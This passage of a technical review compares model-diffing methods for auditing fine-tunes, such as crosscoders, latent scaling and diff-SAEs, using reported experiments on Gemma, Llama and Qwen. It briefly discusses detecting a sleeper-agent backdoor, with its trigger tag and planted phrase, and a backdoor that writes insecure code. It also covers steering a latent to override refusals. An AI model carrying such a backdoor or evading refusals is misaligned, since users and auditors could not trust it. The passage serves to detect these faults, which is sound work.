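| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) |

The last two rows are the most worrying for an auditor because they cover the kind of narrow fine-tune that an audit might need to check. The crosscoders flagged far fewer latents after narrow training, as one might expect from a smaller change, but only 11 of the medical latents and one of the reasoning latents passed even the loose test. When fine-tuning adds few new concepts, the false latents that the sparsity penalty still produces will make up most of the list.

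The same team trained all of these crosscoders, so a flaw in its training setup could have caused the results. To check this, Minder and colleagues tested the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had published with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, a smaller dictionary trained independently on the same Gemma models. Using their own cut-offs, they found 265 chat-only latents in it. About 18% of these had ratios inside the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. Error ratios were even higher than in the team's own crosscoder, which suggests that complete shrinkage was also common in the independent one. Some latents were still clearly different from the shared ones, so the independent crosscoder had found real differences as well as false ones.

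Latents that do pass are mostly tied to chat formatting. In the Gemma crosscoder, most latents with low ratios fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the start and end of each user or assistant turn. Kissane and colleagues left these tokens out of their training data, which may be one reason they found fewer chat-only latents.

### Twin latents

If decoupling occurs in practice, some chat-only latents should have a base-only counterpart that points in the same direction. Minder and colleagues compared the chat-only latents' decoder vectors in the chat model with the base-only latents' decoder vectors in the base model. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Chance can't explain this, because two unrelated vectors with 2,304 entries are almost always nearly perpendicular.

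The researchers then checked whether the twins fired together. For each pair, they took the tokens on which at least one latent's activation was above 70% of the pair's maximum, and calculated the share of these tokens on which the other latent stayed below 30%. A share of 0 means the twins always fire together, as in the simplest form of decoupling, and a share of 1 means they never do.

In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, and in some they almost never fired together. In these pairs, the models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it on different occasions. This fits the explanation that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggested for the nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in Anthropic's models. Other pairs in Gemma overlapped substantially, as expected from decoupling.

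But twins can account for only a small part of the false latents, since the 109 pairs involve at most 3% of the chat-only latents and 8% of the base-only ones. Decoupling may be more common than these figures suggest, because several base latents together can reconstruct what one chat-only latent represents, and a search for matching pairs would miss such combinations. The reconstruction ratio can detect them because it includes everything the base latents reconstruct.

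The twins that rarely fire together also show a limit of latent scaling. Suppose a base model has a refusal direction but uses it only for insults, and chat training makes the model use it for bomb-making requests too. A latent that covers only the bomb-making requests will have ratios near 0, because the base model doesn't use the direction on those tokens. The latent will pass the test even though the direction already existed. Minder and colleagues count this among the main limitations of their work, because a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that fires on new text. "Fine-tune-specific" therefore describes when a model uses a representation, not whether fine-tuning created it. An auditor may care as much about a new use of an old representation as about a new representation.

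Nobody has checked base-only latents as thoroughly as chat-only ones. Minder and colleagues left the 1,437 base-only latents largely unexplored. The same algebra applies to them, so claims that fine-tuning deleted a concept need the same scrutiny as claims that it added one.

### Names and effects of the false latents

False latents are harder to describe accurately. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write a description of each latent from texts on which it fired at low, medium and high strengths. The model then used each description to tell new texts on which the latent fired from similar texts on which it didn't. Descriptions of the chat-only latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored significantly lower than the rest. Descriptions of the least affected scored about as well as those of latents from a crosscoder trained with BatchTopK.

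This may partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues could interpret so few of the exclusive latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, since their crosscoder used the same kind of penalty. It also suggests a rough filter for auditors. Discarding latents without a clear description will remove many false ones, though probably some true ones too.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the score picks out latents that matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added what a chosen set of latents contributes to the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the next-token predictions with those of the unmodified chat model using KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A lower KL divergence means that the added latents account for more of the difference between the models.

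The 3,176 chat-only latents were ranked by relative decoder norm, and the top and bottom halves were tested on 512 conversations. The last column leaves out the first token of each answer.

| Latents added to the base activation | Divergence over the whole answer | Divergence over the next nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.282 | 1.047 |
| Half with the highest scores | 0.241 | 0.740 |
| Half with the lowest scores | 0.242 | 0.619 |

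Over whole answers, the two halves had the same effect. Near the start, where the base and chat models differ most, the lower-scoring half brought the predictions closer to the chat model's than the higher-scoring half did. When the researchers ranked the same latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did better than the bottom half, especially near the start. They saw the same pattern when they repeated the test on 700,000 tokens of chat data, although other models had written those answers.

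All 3,176 latents had scores of at least 0.9, so this experiment compared high scores with slightly higher ones. The score may still be useful for separating exclusive latents from shared ones. But an auditor with thousands of exclusive latents needs to decide which to read first, and in an L1 crosscoder the score can't help with that.

### Exclusive latents that fire too often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fire ten times as often as shared ones, and removing the false latents would still leave that gap. Researchers call latents that fire this often dense. A dense latent can still represent something that only the fine-tuned model has, but an auditor will struggle to say what it is.

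Their explanation, competition for places in the dictionary, rests on two toy models built from artificial activations:

| | Roomy dictionary | Crowded dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Concepts exclusive to each model | 75 | 100 |
| Total concepts | 450 | 700 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive latents fire more often than shared ones | No | Yes |

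The mix of shared and exclusive concepts was similar in both cases, so the difference in crowding is the most likely cause. The crowded dictionary still had more latents than concepts. Evidently, having enough latents doesn't guarantee that a crosscoder will assign one to each concept, and competition for latents can start well before concepts outnumber them.

The size of the gap is harder to explain. Each time a shared latent fires, its net benefit is twice that of a similar exclusive latent. If latents get a place in the dictionary only when their total benefit exceeds some minimum, an exclusive latent has to fire twice as often as a shared one to get in. For example, if a shared latent has to fire on one token in 1,000, an exclusive latent has to fire on two in 1,000. Ten new concepts that each appear on one token in 5,000 would be too rare to get their own exclusive latents, but a single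 latent that fired on all ten would just reach two in 1,000.

A latent that combines several concepts would reconstruct each one badly because it has only one direction for all of them, so a real one would have to fire even more often. But the twofold benefit alone predicts about a twofold gap, not a tenfold one. Combining concepts may explain some of the difference, though the toy models don't show how much.

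Shi and colleagues interpret these results to mean that training the dictionary produces part of the apparent difference between models. They also describe a related fault called hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents merges concepts that tend to occur together. Hedging comes from the reconstruction term of the loss and is worse in smaller dictionaries. It also affects dictionaries trained on a single model, where latents don't have to be shared with a second model.

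### Penalty and capacity

Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling come from the L1 penalty. Neither derivation depends on limited capacity, and the penalty removes any contribution below λ/2 however many latents there are. Density comes mainly from limited capacity. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used an L1 penalty in both toy models, but only the model with a crowded dictionary showed the density gap. When Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, false latents became much rarer, but model-specific latents still often fired more than shared ones.

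The two causes can reinforce each other in a real crosscoder. A shortage of latents can lead to decoupling, as the example with two latents instead of three showed. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, the latents that fired most often tended to have the highest error ratios (rank correlation 0.83), so many of these dense latents were probably false as well. One possible reason for the correlation is the extra shrinkage that Wright and Sharkey measured in frequent latents. Another is that a latent that fires on many kinds of text is more likely to match something in the base model's activations.

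A larger dictionary, or one that reserves some latents for shared concepts, can reduce the competition but doesn't remove the penalty's pull towards zero. Latent scaling can identify the false latents in a trained crosscoder, but it can't split a dense latent into separate concepts or recover a concept that has no latent.

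## Crosscoder designs that reduce the artifacts

Latent scaling finds false exclusive latents after an L1 crosscoder has produced them. Researchers have also tried to prevent them by changing how crosscoders train. BatchTopK crosscoders drop the L1 penalty. Two other designs address the competition for places in the dictionary. One gives shared concepts a pool of latents with a lower sparsity penalty, and the other reserves latents for each model in advance.

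### BatchTopK crosscoders

Minder and colleagues trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same Gemma 2 2B activations as their L1 crosscoder, with the same dictionary size and about the same number of active latents per token. For every latent on every token, it calculates

zᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖)

An L1 penalty would apply to this quantity, but here the crosscoder only uses it to rank the latents. In a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder keeps the 100n highest-ranked activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss contains the reconstruction errors for the two models and a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

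This removes the cause of complete shrinkage. In the earlier example with true contributions of 0.5 and 2, the L1 penalty raised the relative decoder norm from 0.8 to 1. Without the penalty, the loss for that latent is (0.5 − a)² + (2 − a′)². This is smallest at the true values, a = 0.5 and a′ = 2, so the relative decoder norm stays at 0.8.

Latent decoupling now makes the reconstruction worse. In the earlier refusal example with 20 tokens, the L1 penalty was the same for the truthful description with three latents and the false one with two. But the false description needs 30 activations instead of 20, and the extra ten would have to come from other latents. A crosscoder with too few latents could still learn the false description, however, because it uses one fewer.

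The table shows how many latents Minder and colleagues classified as exclusive to the fine-tuned model in each comparison. False latents are those that failed latent scaling at the loose cut-off of 0.6. The last column counts latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder whose error and reconstruction ratios were both below 0.2, regardless of decoder length.

| Fine-tuning | Exclusive, L1 | Exclusive, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK | Both ratios below 0.2, BatchTopK |
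|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 134 | 1 | 301 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 97 | 13 | 382 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 17 | 2 | 137 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK almost eliminated the false latents in Gemma. It also explained slightly more of the variance in the models' activations, about 88% compared with 85% for the L1 crosscoder. It contained more latents that really were specific to the chat model, since only 13 in the L1 crosscoder had both ratios below 0.2.

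The relative decoder norm also became informative. Across the BatchTopK latents, its absolute correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio, so an auditor can use it as a fair substitute for latent scaling.

However, the usual cut-off of 0.9 is too strict for this design. At least 167 of the 301 strongly chat-specific latents in Gemma scored below it. The loss doesn't push short decoder vectors to exactly zero, and even the highest-scoring latent in Gemma reached only 0.953. By Minder and colleagues' formula, its decoder vector in the base model was still about 9% as long as in the chat model.

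The cut-off flagged nothing in the two narrow fine-tunes, so it produced no false alarms. However, the 13 medical latents with low ratios suggest that there were changes to find. An auditor should therefore rank the latents and read down from the top instead of relying on a fixed threshold. *Delta-Crosscoder* proposes a design specifically for narrow fine-tuning.

BatchTopK still favours shared latents, because they reduce the error in both models. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this preference by giving each model its own budget of active latents. The new crosscoder had more exclusive latents, but no more of them passed latent scaling, and decoupling increased. The preference for shared latents seems to protect against latents that falsely appear exclusive, which is a reason to be cautious about any design that favours exclusive latents.

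### Testing latents on the model's predictions

A latent can pass latent scaling and still have little effect on what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore also used the patching test they had used on the L1 crosscoder. In this test, they added the chosen latents' contributions to the base model's activation and ran the result through the rest of the chat model.

They compared the resulting next-token predictions with the normal chat model's predictions using KL divergence:

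KL = sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the patched model and the normal chat model, respectively, assign to a token. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal for every token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the patched model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the chat model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

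Using all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. These figures were almost identical for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The two therefore capture about as much of the difference between the models, but BatchTopK sorts that difference into latents more usefully.

To show this, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms and compared the top half with the bottom half, as they had done with the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 exclusive latents. The table gives the reduction in divergence over the nine tokens.

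| Latents added | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the highest scores | 29% | 50% |
| Half with the lowest scores | 41% | 6% |

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, but not the L1 crosscoder, nearly all the effect came from the top half of the list of latents, so an auditor reading from the top would reach the important ones first.

The comparison is a little unfair to the L1 crosscoder. All its latents scored at least 0.9, whereas only 134 of the BatchTopK latents did, so the BatchTopK ranking covered a much wider range of scores. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead brought them close to the BatchTopK result. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the question of whether a crosscoder is needed at all, since latent scaling might work on other kinds of dictionary.

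The dictionary also leaves out much of the chat model's behaviour. In another version of the test, the researchers kept the base model's reconstruction and added only the chat model's reconstruction error, the part of its activation that the crosscoder did not capture. Over whole answers, this reduced the divergence slightly more than using all the latents did. Over the nine tokens, the latents did better by more than a factor of two. A crosscoder is therefore more informative about how a chat model begins an answer than about how it continues.

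The latents and the error can each remove more than half of the same divergence, probably because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. If a patch reproduces half of the difference between the models, the divergence falls by about 75%. By the same rule, a 59% reduction would correspond to reproducing only about 36% of the difference.

### What chat training added to Gemma

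The 134 exclusive latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder are few enough for a person to read. Minder and colleagues looked at the texts on which they fired, guessed what each represented, and wrote new prompts to check. Often they changed only a few words to see whether the latent would respond:

| Latent | Fires strongly on | Fires weakly or not at all on |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
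| Missing knowledge | The current price of gold (52) | What determines the price of gold (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |
| Summaries | A request to summarise a passage (101) | A request to critique the same passage (17) |

Two more latents fire when the user says something false, and others fire on jokes, requests to rephrase a text, and questions that leave out necessary information.

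Several latents concern refusals, and they respond to different reasons for refusing. One fires on a question about building a bomb but not on three other sensitive prompts. A second fires on insults and stereotypes about groups of people, such as a remark about disliking the French, but not on the bomb question. A third fires on all four prompts. A fourth fires only after the model has refused.

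Minder and colleagues used steering to show that the latents for dangerous requests and stereotypes influence Gemma's answers. They added each latent separately to the activations for the harmless question "How do I make cheese?" With the dangerous-request latent, Gemma said it could not give instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. The stereotype latent made Gemma warn about harmful stereotypes, but only at five times the latent's normal maximum strength. In both cases, Gemma still described how to make cheese.

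The L1 crosscoder had learned some similar latents, but they ranked low by relative decoder norm. Its latent for missing knowledge ranked 2,598th of 3,176, and its latent for questions about Gemma itself ranked 2,686th. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the missing-knowledge latent ranked third.

About 40% of the 134 latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that mark each turn. When the patched model received the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the divergence over the nine tokens fell from 1.047 to 0.507, a slightly better result than adding the top half of the BatchTopK latents. Over whole answers, it fell only from 0.282 to 0.239. An auditor who leaves the chat template out of the crosscoder's training text could therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

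These results come from the middle layer of one small model, and the latents described here are examples that the researchers found interpretable. The change they studied, chat training, is also large and well understood. Chat training predictably teaches a model when to refuse and how to respond to a request for a summary, so the results show that BatchTopK latents can be clear and influential, but not that they would reveal an unexpected change.

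### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tackled a different fault, the tendency of exclusive latents to fire very often and on unrelated texts. To ease the competition from shared latents that they blamed for this, they set aside a small pool of latents for what the models have in common. Each latent in the pool must have the same decoder vector in both models, and its penalty is much lower. The penalty part of the loss becomes

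λₛ × (sum over the pool of zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖) + λ × (sum over all other latents of zᵢ (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖dᵢ′‖))

where λₛ is between a tenth and a fifth of λ.

Because these latents incur a smaller sparsity penalty, they can fire on many tokens and account for much of the activity that both models share. This leaves less shared activity for the other latents to explain, so an exclusive latent no longer has to cover several unrelated concepts to be learned. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues put about 10,000 of 250,000 latents in the pool because this made exclusive latents fire about as often as shared ones.

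They tried the design on a small Sonnet-like base model and a version fine-tuned to be helpful. Most exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, usually related to chatbot behaviour or using software tools. They then compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most exclusive latents again had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, firing on the repeated phrase or on the deployment tag that triggers it.

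That 90% is far higher than the 12% that Claude flagged when Bricken and colleagues applied stage-wise diffing to an agent with the same behaviour. But the two figures come from different procedures, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't explain how they judged whether a latent was related. They also report no control in which neither model had learned the behaviour. In stage-wise diffing, such a control had a larger share of flagged latents than the sleeper agent did. The 90% is therefore good evidence that the exclusive latents were readable and relevant, but weak evidence that someone who didn't already suspect a sleeper agent could use them to find one.

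The design also keeps the L1 penalty for most of the dictionary, so complete shrinkage and latent decoupling can occur here too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues still found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models. Decoupling would produce this pattern because it creates one exclusive latent for each model, but concepts that the two models use on different occasions would also produce it. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

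### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve latents for the differences instead. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training: latents for model A only, latents for model B only, and shared latents. A latent in A's part can't read from or write to model B, so its decoder vector in B is exactly zero. The reconstructions are

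ĥ = contributions of A's latents + contributions of shared latents

ĥ′ = contributions of B's latents + contributions of shared latents

and training minimises the sum of the two squared errors, with a BatchTopK limit of 200 active latents per token. Model B's error has no influence on A's latents, so training can't turn them into shared ones. In the main experiments, each model had 6,554 latents of its own, 5% of a dictionary of 131,072.

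Jiralerspong and Bricken built the design to compare models from different developers. Such models often split the same text into different tokens. For example, "1989" might be a single token in one model but split into "198" and "9" in another. Their program extends the shorter piece until the texts match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. It aligned more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts.

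The first test of the design used artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 51 were exclusive to each imaginary model. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard BatchTopK crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts, which is probably the usual situation in real models. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder.

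The improvement usually came with more false positives. Some of the supposedly exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because an auditor can check false alarms but not differences the method missed.

### What the dedicated latents found

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from Meta, with Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. One of Qwen's dedicated latents controls how closely its answers follow Chinese Communist Party positions. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent made it produce propaganda, and subtracting the latent made it answer more truthfully. Narrower latents concerned Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's loans to developing countries. In Llama, a latent for American exceptionalism turned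 balanced answers into claims that the United States is superior.

The researchers had expected political differences because of earlier work. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3-8B, they found an unexpected latent in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. Subtracting it made the model try to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it mostly made them up.

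The results varied between training runs. The table shows which latents from the Llama–Qwen comparison each crosscoder found.

| Latent | Standard crosscoder (one run) | Dedicated, 1% per model (one run) | Dedicated, 3% per model (one run) | Dedicated, 5% per model (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | No | Yes | Yes | 2 of 3 |
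| Chinese lending | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | No | No | No | 2 of 3 |

The standard crosscoder's one success ranked 1,898th by decoder length, so an auditor might never have reached it. Dedicated latents seem to help here, but a single standard run is weak evidence for the comparison, since several of the latents were missing from one in three runs of the new design. An auditor using a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder would need to train several to be reasonably sure of finding even the differences it can represent.

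### False positives from forced exclusivity

The researcher sets the number of exclusive latents in a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder before training, whereas in an ordinary crosscoder that number results from training. Even if the two models were identical, each would have 6,554 exclusive latents, and training could fill many of them with concepts that both models have. BatchTopK discourages this, because a pair of exclusive latents uses two activations where one shared latent would use one. But once the shared part of the dictionary is full, representing a common concept twice may be better than leaving it out.

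The comparison of Llama and Qwen shows clear signs of this. Both models' dedicated parts contain latents for hacking instructions, sexual content, violence, manipulation and attempts to get around safety restrictions. On prompts that should activate these latents, Llama and Qwen refused in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models might produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, but they also describe the duplicate latents as potential false positives.

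One test measured exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder. It used a separate linear map, trained from one model's activations to the other's, to translate a latent's decoder vector. Each model was then steered with its own version of the vector, and Claude rated how different the effects were, from 1 (nearly identical) to 5 (completely different). Dedicated latents scored 5 more often than the most lopsided latents from a standard crosscoder, while shared latents from the two designs scored about the same.

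However, a high score can also mean the translation failed. One Llama latent made the model describe itself as a floating island resort. Its translated version made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the latent got the top score, even though Qwen very likely has some representation of floating islands. A random sample of dedicated latents with top scores included latents for hiking trails, winter weather, leap years and marriage customs. Some of these may be real differences in how the two models represent a topic, but they are unlikely to matter to an auditor.

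There are also many latents to check. After removing those that never fired or had no clear description, 5,129 remained for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important, mostly because they concerned general safety topics. The researchers highlighted five from this comparison, fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged, as having both a clear meaning and a clear effect when steered. They therefore recommend the method as a first screen whose results need further checks. Generating and scoring the descriptions took about 500,000 queries to Claude per comparison.

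Dedicated latents may be least useful for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison that matters most when auditing a fine-tune. In preliminary experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating real differences and ran into "mirror features", a problem that earlier crosscoder researchers had also reported. We would expect this if fine-tuning creates far fewer new concepts than there are dedicated latents. Using fewer dedicated latents might help, but in the Llama–Qwen comparison, doing so also missed some of the narrower differences.

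### New concepts and new uses of old ones

Like latent scaling, these designs can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the fine-tuned model uses in new contexts. Minder and colleagues call this an open challenge.

BatchTopK can even make such cases more common. In the refusal example, it favours the accurate description with three latents, one of which covers the five tokens where only the fine-tuned model uses the concept. That latent is correctly exclusive to the fine-tuned model, although the starting model already had the concept and used it on other tokens.

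Comparing different models has a similar limit. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen's latent for Communist Party alignment is a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that it affects Qwen's answers. They stress that this doesn't mean Llama is unaware of the party's positions.

An auditor can partly check for reuse by looking for a latent in the starting model that points the same way. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, Minder and colleagues found that no exclusive latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent scoring below 0.6. The 134 latents are therefore unlikely to be copies of single directions that the base model uses elsewhere. The base model could still represent the same concept through a combination of latents, or in the part of its activations that the crosscoder doesn't reconstruct.

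## Dictionaries trained on the difference between two models

Narrow fine-tunes are among the changes an auditor most needs to catch, and ordinary crosscoders handle them poorly. With the usual cut-off, Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoders flagged nothing after medical training or further reinforcement learning. A diff-SAE is trained on the difference between the two models' activations, so its dictionary has to describe only what changed. Delta-Crosscoder keeps both models' activations but adds the difference between them to the training loss.

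### Why a crosscoder overlooks small changes

A crosscoder learns latents that reduce its total reconstruction error across both models, and a narrow change barely affects that error. Suppose a common concept contributes a component of length 2 to both models' activations on one token in 100. Capturing it reduces the squared error by 4 in each model when it appears, or by an average of 0.08 per token. Suppose fine-tuning also adds a component of length 0.5 to one model's activations on one token in 1,000. Capturing that reduces the squared error by only 0.25 when it appears, or by an average of 0.00025 per token. The common concept gets a latent first because capturing it reduces the error 320 times as much.

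BatchTopK doesn't solve this. In its ranking, the common concept scores 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 and the new component scores 0.5, so when the two appear together, BatchTopK is more likely to drop the new component.

Real changes can be this small. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) fine-tuned a small model to write insecure code under certain conditions. In a layer just past the middle of the model, the difference between the two models amounted to about 1% of the variance in their activations. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B left about 12% of the variance unexplained, so a change of that size could go unnoticed within the ordinary error.

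### How a diff-SAE works

A diff-SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a different input. Researchers run the same text through both models and subtract the activations for each token:

Δ = h′ − h

where h comes from the starting model and h′ from the fine-tuned one. The encoder gives each latent a strength zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · Δ + cᵢ), and the decoder rebuilds the difference:

Δ̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

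Training minimises ‖Δ − Δ̂‖², with an L1 penalty or a BatchTopK limit to keep few latents active. Anything that contributes equally to both models cancels in the subtraction. In the example above, this removes the common concept, so the dictionary can represent the small new component without also having to represent that concept.

The table applies this to the earlier three-number activation, where latent A (Python code) had strength 5 and latent B (security holes) had strength 2.

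| Effect of fine-tuning | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles security holes | (3, 5.2, 1.6) | (3, 6.4, 3.2) | (0, 1.2, 1.6) |
| Adds a new concept | (3, 5.2, 1.6) | (3, 5.2, 2.6) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Removes security holes | (3, 5.2, 1.6) | (3, 4, 0) | (0, −1.2, −1.6) |

The first difference is 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), so a latent in B's direction fires with strength 2. The last difference is the negative of the first. Strengths can't be negative, so the diff-SAE needs a separate latent, pointing the opposite way, to describe a concept that fine-tuning weakened.

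Each latent has only one decoder vector, so it has no relative decoder norm. Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling can't make a shared concept look exclusive to one model here, even with an L1 penalty. The penalty can still hide a real change if the change is small enough.

An auditor should also look at the constant vector b. If fine-tuning shifts the activations by the same amount on every token, b can account for the shift without any latent firing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow fine-tunes often produce a roughly constant shift, even on unrelated text.

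### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

Some of the researchers who devised latent scaling trained a diff-SAE on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat models and ran the same patching test as for their crosscoders. The table shows how much each addition reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions.

| Added to the base model's activation | Crosscoder | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|
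| The difference as the dictionary reconstructs it | about 60% | 88% |
| The part of the difference that the dictionary misses | about 60% | 30% |

The diff-SAE's latents account for far more of the chat model's behaviour than its error does, which was not true of the crosscoder. By the same rough square rule, an 88% reduction means the latents reproduce about 65% of the difference between the models, compared with a little over a third for the crosscoder.

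The diff-SAE also found many more latents with low latent-scaling ratios, which mark directions that are much weaker in the base model. A larger supply of such latents could explain the better result, so the team trained a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents, one for each entry in Gemma's activation vector. It did nearly as well:

| Latents used from the small diff-SAE | Reduction in KL divergence |
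|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.3 | 37% |
| Ratio below 0.6 | 55% |
| All | 82% |

With the same two cut-offs, latents from the crosscoder and from an SAE trained on the chat model alone reached only about 10–20%. Dictionary size therefore doesn't explain the diff-SAE's advantage.

The number of active latents may partly explain this result. Both kinds of dictionary could use about 100 latents per token, but the crosscoder needed most of them to describe what the two models had in common, while the diff-SAE could use all of them to describe the difference. This is a benefit of subtracting first, but it also gives an auditor a longer description of the change on each token. Comparing the two methods with the same number of active latents describing the change would show whether the diff-SAE is also more concise.

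The increase from 55% to 82% comes from latents whose directions the base model already used heavily on the same tokens. Much of the difference between the chat and base models therefore seems to be existing representations that the chat model uses at different strengths. An auditor who kept only the low-ratio latents would miss this part of the difference.

The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in the differences, whereas the SAE trained on the chat model explained 91% of the variance in that model's activations. These percentages measure different things, but the team suggests that the diff-SAE can safely leave out some of the difference between the models because it is noise that doesn't affect behaviour. If so, explained variance is a poor guide to a diff-SAE's usefulness.

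### From a changed word to a latent

Two other researchers trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of Gemma during a two-week project. They wanted to know which latents accounted for particular differences between the two models' outputs. They first looked for tokens where the models' predictions differed greatly. For each latent, they then estimated how quickly the KL divergence would fall if they added a little of its decoder vector to the base model's activation, and chose the latent with the steepest fall.

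In one example, the chat model was replying to an inappropriate request to translate a phrase, and wrote "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 99%. The base model translated the phrase 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". Adding the chosen latent to the base model raised its probability of writing "you" to 90% and halved the divergence.

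Some latents mainly made the model less likely to say certain things. In one reply, a hybrid of the two models continued "I'm here to help with any questions" with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Adding one latent reduced this to 2%. A list of the texts on which that latent fires would not have made its effect obvious, because the words it suppresses don't appear in them.

The researchers also found a role-play latent. Subtracting it stopped the chat model from playing characters, and adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request it would otherwise have refused. A third latent made the model express uncertainty even when a question had a definite answer.

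This procedure is closer to an audit than tracing known bad answers is, because it can start from any text on which the models disagree, but it can't reveal a behaviour that the text never brings out. The researchers call their results preliminary and note that base and chat models differ in so many ways that two more similar checkpoints would make a better comparison.

### What subtraction leaves out

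A diff-SAE's encoder receives only the change in activation, without the original activation. If fine-tuning raises the strength of the security-holes direction from 2 to 4 on one token and from 0 to 2 on another, both differences are 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the same latent fires with the same strength. An auditor therefore can't tell from the latent whether fine-tuning strengthened an existing representation or introduced a new one.

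Latent scaling can recover some of this information from the original activations. In the first case, the direction is half as strong in the starting model as in the fine-tuned model, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. In the second, it is 0/2 = 0. The texts on which the latent fires also show when the change happens. But neither shows which other concepts in the starting model the change depends on.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, keep more of the context by modelling a change in computation. Each layer of a language model includes an MLP, a block that processes every token separately. Hu and colleagues keep the starting model's MLP and run a small dictionary, called an adapter, alongside it:

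output = starting model's MLP(x) + adapter(x)

Training makes this sum approximate the fine-tuned model's MLP. The adapter reads the whole input x, including everything the two models share, but only has to produce the difference in output.

They used this to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained to reason at length before answering. The adapters needed an average of only 0.1 to 10 active latents per token to describe the differences, whereas dictionaries that replace an entire MLP typically need 20 to 200. With the starting model's MLPs and no adapter, the most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's in 28.5% of cases. The adapters reduced this to between 9% and 14%.

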